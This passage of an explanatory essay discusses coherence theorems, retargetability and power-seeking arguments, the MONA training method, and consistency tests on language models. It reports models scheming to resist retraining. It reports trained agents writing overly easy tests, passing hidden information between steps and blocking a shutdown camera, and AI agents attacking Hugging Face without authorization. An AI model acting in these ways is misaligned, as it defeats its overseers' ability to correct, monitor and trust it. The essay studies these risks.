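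Extending the horizon makes the agent more careful by giving it a reason to stay in operation. Its reward function is the same in both cases and includes no explicit reward for survival. Increasing the penalty for the −100 outcome wouldn't help in the last round, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. The designers would have to raise the reward for the safe reply instead. The model is much simpler than most real deployments, since it has a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly.

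### Can useful AI stay myopic?

Byrnes thinks debates about expected utility maximization become clearer if we ask how much an agent cares about the future. He wouldn't consider a mind smart if it had no preferences about the future, not even ones implied by its behavior, because it would just writhe around. An agent that cares about the future has a reason to protect its ability to affect the future, unless something else it cares about overrides that reason.

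He applies this to language models that scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In his view, training has taught these models to want to be helpful and honest now and to stay that way. The second preference is about the future, so a model with it may resist retraining even though its values are harmless.

Byrnes hasn't found a convincing argument that an AI's concern for the distant future must crowd out everything else it cares about. Some people expect this to happen once the AI becomes smart enough, even if it cares only a little about the distant future and a lot about being honest or obedient. But an AI that wants to follow a norm is unlikely to change itself so that it stops wanting to, because that plan looks bad by its current preferences.

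The most direct attempt to combine usefulness with a short horizon is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It separates how far ahead the agent optimizes from how far ahead its overseer looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a success at step 10 also reinforces the actions at steps 1 to 9 that led to it. Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus the overseer's rating of how promising it looks. The agent can learn to set up a later success if the overseer recognizes the setup as a good idea, but it can't learn to do so just because the setup worked.

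They tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this. In the second, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training led it to pass hidden information from one step to the next. In the third, an agent in a small grid world pushed boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after one box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view and push in more, but the MONA agent didn't.

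The camera experiment resembles the shutdown cases, because the agent benefits from blocking the camera only through later reward. It supports the idea that an agent won't learn to keep itself running if training never rewards it for what happens afterward. But the environment was tiny, and the method doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step.

MONA also shows why Byrnes's point doesn't rule out useful myopic systems. An agent that cares only about approval for its present action can carry out a long project if the overseer approves each step with the final goal in mind. Byrnes suspects that people work somewhat like this. He thinks almost everything they do is immediately rewarding, but that making a long-term plan, or taking its first step, can be rewarding at the time because other people approve.

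The foresight then has to come from the overseer, which limits both the method's benefit and its safety. If a brilliant strategy looks pointless to the overseer, the agent won't learn it, although ordinary training might have found it by trial and error. And if the overseer thinks it wise to acquire more money or computing power for later, the agent will learn to acquire them, even though their later use is not part of its objective. The method removes only the agent's incentive to seek power in ways its overseer would not endorse.

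Developers may still be tempted to give up short horizons for better performance. Byrnes notes that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence on it than agents that also care about something else. Myopic AI systems could therefore be safe themselves but still lose influence to more patient systems, unless people avoid building patient systems or limit the resources they can gather.

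## Agents with limited computation and agents shaped by training

No real agent has enough computation to check all its preferences for inconsistencies, or to find the optimal policies that Turner and colleagues' theorems describe. Training also gives an AI system whatever habits scored well, so the system doesn't choose them itself. Both arguments therefore need versions that apply to agents well short of ideal rationality.

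### When losses make an agent more coherent

The threat of a loss doesn't change an agent by itself. AI Impacts lists four conditions that have to hold first:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The loss is likely enough and large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of the loss makes the agent want to be consistent. (It could instead conclude that losing money is good, because it liked every trade that led to the loss.)
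- The agent can change its own preferences.

The repair must also use fewer resources than it saves. Omohundro assumed this when he said that an AI would fix only the vulnerabilities it could fix without using too many resources.

Just detecting incoherent preferences can take a lot of computation. To know all its preferences among 1,000 options, an agent has to consider 499,500 pairs. If each option is a plan that settles 30 yes-or-no questions, there are more than a billion options, and no agent will compare every pair. AI Impacts adds that an agent may have no easy access to its own preferences, which may not even be well defined.

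Whether a repair is worth its cost depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the agent with the pizza cycle expects to meet one trader a year, who will lead it around the cycle once and take $3. Removing the cycle would cost $20 in computation today. If the agent's γ is 0.9 per year, the savings from next year on are worth 3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $27, so it should make the repair. If its γ is 0.8, they are worth only $12, and it does better by keeping the cycle. A short-sighted agent therefore has less reason to make itself coherent.

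The pressure toward coherence can also come from an agent's creators. This is probably the more important case for current AI systems, since training changes a model whether or not the model can detect problems with its own preferences. But training corrects only inconsistencies that appear in the training tasks and lower the score. AI Impacts also doubts that creators want coherence as a separate goal. The owner of the gym program wants it to act on the owner's preferences, so the program will become more consistent only to the extent that those preferences are consistent.

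AI Impacts concludes that there is generally some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

The theorem about final states has a version for policies that are only approximately optimal. In the exact version, an agent that could move between rooms A, B and C but always stays put is optimal only if all three rooms have the same value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* sketches the approximate version, and we can fill in the steps.

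Suppose that, from any state and at any time, the policy ends with a final value within ε of the best it could still have reached. Suppose also that it chooses inconsistently between two states X and Y, moving to X from one place and to Y from another when both were available each time. Write x for the final value the policy gets after moving to X, and y for the final value it gets after moving to Y. When the agent chose X it could have had y, so x is at least y − ε. When it chose Y it could have had x, so y is at least x − ε. Together,

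|x − y| ≤ ε

Inconsistent choices now limit how far apart the two values can be, rather than forcing them to be equal. If ε is 0.1, the agent that always stays put could value the three rooms at 1, 1.05 and 1.1, but not at 1, 2 and 3.

The limit gets weaker when we link several inconsistencies together, because small differences add up. Suppose there are eleven rooms in a row, and an agent that always stays put has time for a single move to a neighboring room. If ε is 0.1, neighboring rooms can differ in value by at most 0.1, but the last room can still be worth 1 more than the first. If the agent has time for ten moves and still stays put, the last room can be worth at most 0.1 more than the first, because the agent could walk from one to the other. So the approximate theorem restricts an agent most when it has time to reach many outcomes.

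Wentworth and Lorell think this answers the objection that coherence theorems apply only to perfectly optimal agents. It does, provided we know roughly how large the agent's mistakes are. If they can be as large as the difference between its best and worst outcomes, the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimality assumption in the power-seeking theorems with retargetability, a property of a decision procedure that takes some parameter, such as a utility function, as input.

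Let A be the set containing only "shut down", and let B contain the outcomes that require staying on. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ, and p(B | θ) for the same with B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a way of rearranging the parameter, turning θ into θ′, such that

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)

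The counting then works as it did for swapped rewards. In each orbit, at least as many parameters favor staying on as favor shutting down. If n rearrangements work and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many favor staying on.

This has little to do with maximizing, as the earlier robot example shows. The robot can shut down, or it can stay on and get A or B, and its utilities for these three options are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that it stays on under five procedures. Each of the three main rows covers two of the six orders.

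| Utility of shutting down | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann | Satisficer | Random outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The minimizer picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The Boltzmann procedure picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes picks a worse one. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with utility of at least 3.

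The average is two-thirds in every column, whether or not the procedure maximizes utility, because none of the five procedures depends on the outcomes' labels. Across the six orders, each outcome has each utility equally often, so each procedure picks each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three outcomes require staying on.

The satisficer's tendency is weaker than the average suggests. Staying on is more likely than shutting down in only two of the six orders and equally likely in the other four. (A caption in the paper also gives two-thirds for the satisficer, which doesn't match the paper's own figures.) The theorem still holds, because shutting down is never more likely than staying on.

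Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. One such procedure, which resembles a bounded agent, considers a few options at random and takes the best of them. Suppose there are 100 final outcomes, one of which is "off", and the agent draws ten at random. Even if "off" is its favorite, the agent has only about a 10% chance of considering it.

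This applies to agents that choose among outcomes and then bring about the one they chose. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man player that presses buttons at random will probably die early, but one that picks a random final screen and can reach it will usually have to survive for a while first.

Some procedures aren't retargetable. A robot that always shuts down, regardless of its utility function, makes the same choice when we change that function. A system that copies what people did in similar situations may also be hard to redirect this way, because no utility function determines its behavior.

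### Why more capable training may be easier to redirect

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses dangerous rooms and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards it gets for the items, so it isn't retargetable toward other rooms.

Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, one of the others contains a sword, and the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave to get the sword. The algorithm is retargetable because it is good enough to find the sword.

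From examples like this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and so will more often produce agents that seek power. They wrote in 2022 that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, but only because agents at the time couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. That reason may not apply to later, more capable agents.

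It also matters what a procedure can be retargeted toward. At the start of the game the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down the ladder, and that a procedure considers only the immediate reward for each action. For most ways of assigning those rewards, the procedure will choose one of the other four actions and the player will die. To predict survival, the procedure must be retargetable over final outcomes rather than single moves.

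Even then, the count weights every rearrangement equally, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build unaligned AI that seeks power over the world.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training rules out some of the goals in an orbit, so a trained agent's goals aren't a random draw from the whole orbit. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. They assume the agent learns some reward function, which need not be the one its designers used.

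They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit this training perfectly. When Langosco and colleagues tested agents in levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents ignored it and went to the end.

To see how the shutdown argument works, imagine that we train a robot in one building and then move it to another, where it has never been. In the new building it can shut down or go to any of three rooms and stay there. The argument has three steps:

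1. Training never involved the new building, so it tells us nothing about how much the robot values being off or being in one of the new rooms. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms, we get another goal that fits the training equally well.
2. As we saw when discussing short horizons, if shutting down was optimal before such a swap, it no longer is afterward, provided that γ is high enough.
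3. Each of the three rooms allows a different swap. So for every compatible goal that favors shutting down, at least three favor staying on.

With n such rooms, the robot avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is three-quarters here.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
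- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor γ is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

γ is high enough only if the expected number of visits to the other state, with later visits counting for less, is more than one. A robot that arrives at a room on the tenth step and then stays there meets this condition when γ⁹/(1 − γ) > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.82.

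The ban on negative rewards is important. Suppose every state, including "off", has a reward of −1. The robot receives the penalty once if it shuts down, but at every step while it stays on, so it should shut down as soon as it can.

This example depends on how the model treats shutdown. Turner and colleagues' robot collects the reward for "off" forever, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects it once. Suppose γ is 0.9, the only alternative to shutting down is one room that the robot can enter on the next step, and the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the robot collects the reward for "off" forever, shutting down is optimal half the time. If it collects that reward only once, shutting down is optimal only 5% of the time, because the reward for "off" has to be more than ten times the room's reward per step.

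Step 1 also seems to need an assumption that isn't on the list. Suppose the robot could have walked from the first building into the new one during training but never did. If a swap puts a large reward in the new building, staying in the first may not have been optimal, in which case the new goal doesn't fit the training. This problem doesn't arise if the robot had no way to reach the new building during training.

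The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept, and CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. On new levels, the agents went to the end, where they had always found the coin, rather than acting as if their rewards had been drawn anew. Learned goals seem to carry over to new situations by resemblance, so whether a robot would want to be off depends on how much being off resembles the things it learned to value. Tarsney argues more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful across a wide range of goals and situations.

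Even without assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random, Krakovna and Kramar's argument supports the weaker conclusion that good behavior in training doesn't settle what an agent will do in a situation unlike any it has met. Goals that lead to the same behavior in training can lead to different behavior in a new situation. To learn whether an agent will accept shutdown, developers have to train or test it in situations where shutdown comes up.

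### Turner's second thoughts

Turner doesn't dispute the proofs of the original theorems, but he now thinks the theorems have little practical relevance to alignment because they equate a reward function with the agent's goal. In training, a reward mainly controls how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to the agent's behavior. A chess robot that gets a reward for each win might come to want to win, or to want to attack the enemy king, or it might just acquire habits that tend to win games. We can't learn which by counting reward functions.

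Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote to their paper that a trained agent may not pursue the reward outside the situations it encountered in training.

Richard Ngo criticized Turner's decision to study optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computation to find. For example, humans who were optimal at reproducing would presumably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help us predict what actual humans do. Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, as long as we then ask which differences from reality matter. He has since said that Ngo was right, and that failing to listen to him was a serious error that made the work much less useful.

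Ngo also questioned whether training would produce agents that plan. Perhaps neural networks easily learn rules of conduct but have great difficulty learning to pursue distant consequences. If so, agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without developing instrumental goals. We can't determine whether this is true from a theorem about optimal policies, because such a theorem doesn't model how the agent learns.

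Turner still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan internally. If a trained system represents possible outcomes in its own terms and chooses plans by how highly it values those outcomes, the counting argument can apply to its internal utility function. But we would first need evidence that the system works this way, and then some idea of which internal utility functions training tends to produce.

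Retargetability is easier to test because it is a property of the training process, so researchers don't need to identify the agent's goal. They could train agents on many reward functions in a simulated world and measure how often changing the reward redirects the agents to outcomes that require survival or resources. The result would depend on which reward functions they tried, but it would be evidence about trained agents rather than optimal ones.

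### How consistent language models are

Whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable is partly an empirical question. Economists can test for consistency using only a record of choices, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) surveys the results of such tests on language models.

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more food. No utility function that always favors more food fits both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

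These choices break a rule called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. To measure how badly a model breaks it, economists count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The measure is the largest e that leaves no contradictions, which is 0.8 for the example above and 1 for perfectly consistent choices.

Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budget problems like this about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that each problem involved only two goods and that the study used relatively few budgets, so more demanding tests might find more violations. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Wen later found that assigning a model a persona such as "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially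 less consistent.

Tests of expected utility have had more mixed results. Tak and colleagues (2026) checked models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but models that reasoned more before answering complied far better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in their work on "utility engineering", found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that some of the values revealed by the models' choices were unappealing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then varied the parameters of the choices and found that much incoherence remained. Andrews considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested.

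Models' probabilities are inconsistent too. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation, and measured how much an adversary could gain from the contradictions. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length. More consistent models made more accurate forecasts. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for forecasting real outcomes. Its answers on Paleka and colleagues' tests became more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

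Chandak and colleagues' result fits the weaker version of C2, in which pressure toward competence makes AI systems less exploitable in situations they often meet. It doesn't show that the pressure would make all of a system's preferences consistent. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their decisions, so a model can become more consistent in its forecasts without using them consistently when it acts.

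Consistency seems to improve with model size, newer generations and more reasoning, but not reliably. Most of these tests also use hypothetical questions. A model that allocates a grocery budget consistently may have no preference about what happens next year, and the tests give it no chance to seek power.

It also isn't always clear whose preferences these tests measure. Andrews recommends keeping a model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a test, because there is no obvious reason for its answers in different roles to agree. If a model is coherent only within each role, the argument about coherent agents might apply to the roles and not to the model as a whole.

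### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Andrews proposes using these tests in training as well as evaluation. A developer would generate choice problems, record the model's answers, and penalize the model according to how inconsistent they were, without having to supply correct answers.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. A bettor can sell it two tickets, one for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if it rains and one for 25 cents that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Both prices are fair by the model's own probabilities. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50 whether or not it rains, for a certain profit of 5 cents on a total stake of $1. Andrews's penalty is the largest certain profit of this kind, here 0.05. It is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent.

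A second penalty is based on choices made within a budget, as in the example with apples and bread. A third is based on a joint test of beliefs and preferences, in which the model divides money among payments that each depend on a different event. Andrews found no study that applies this joint test to language models.

He chose these tests because they work with a finite number of answers. The classical axioms cover every comparison an agent could make, and some of them, including continuity, place no constraint on choices from a finite set of options. So a finite record of choices can't settle whether an AI satisfies the axiom that Bales singled out. But if a model passes one of these tests, no further test of the same data can show that it violates the standard of rationality being tested.

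Passing the budget test has a clear meaning only if, for any basket, there is a slightly different one the model would strictly prefer. A model that was indifferent between all baskets could choose anything without being inconsistent. This assumption plays much the same role as Wentworth's measuring stick.

Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behavior. A model that satisfies every axiom acts on some set of probabilities and some utility function, but both could be terrible. He therefore wants the penalties to complement other training signals.

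If developers adopted his proposal, capable models might come to act like expected utility maximizers even if nobody tried to exploit them. C3 would then be closer to the truth, but because developers chose to adopt the proposal. To infer that the models would seek power, we would still need evidence about what they valued and how far ahead they looked.

The penalties could also interfere with safety proposals that leave some of an AI's preferences incomplete. Thornley's POST-agents choose at random between options that lead to shutdown at different times. If a test included such choices, it could count the randomness as inconsistency, and the penalties could then train it away. Andrews acknowledges that strict axioms can rule out reasonable behavior, such as preferring known risks to unknown ones, and suggests weaker axioms for such cases. Developers who wanted an agent to be neutral about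 shutdown would need a similar exception.

AI agents have already taken serious actions that nobody authorized. In July 2026, hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, pursuing a goal that, according to Levine, came from another AI agent rather than a human. We can't tell from such incidents whether either argument is right. The coherence argument is about how an agent's choices fit together across many situations, and the optimal-policy argument is about how many different goals would lead to the same behavior. An agent might break into a server as part of a long-term plan, because training rewarded persistence, or because another agent told it to. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary the agents' goals, training and instructions and see which changes stopped the break-ins.
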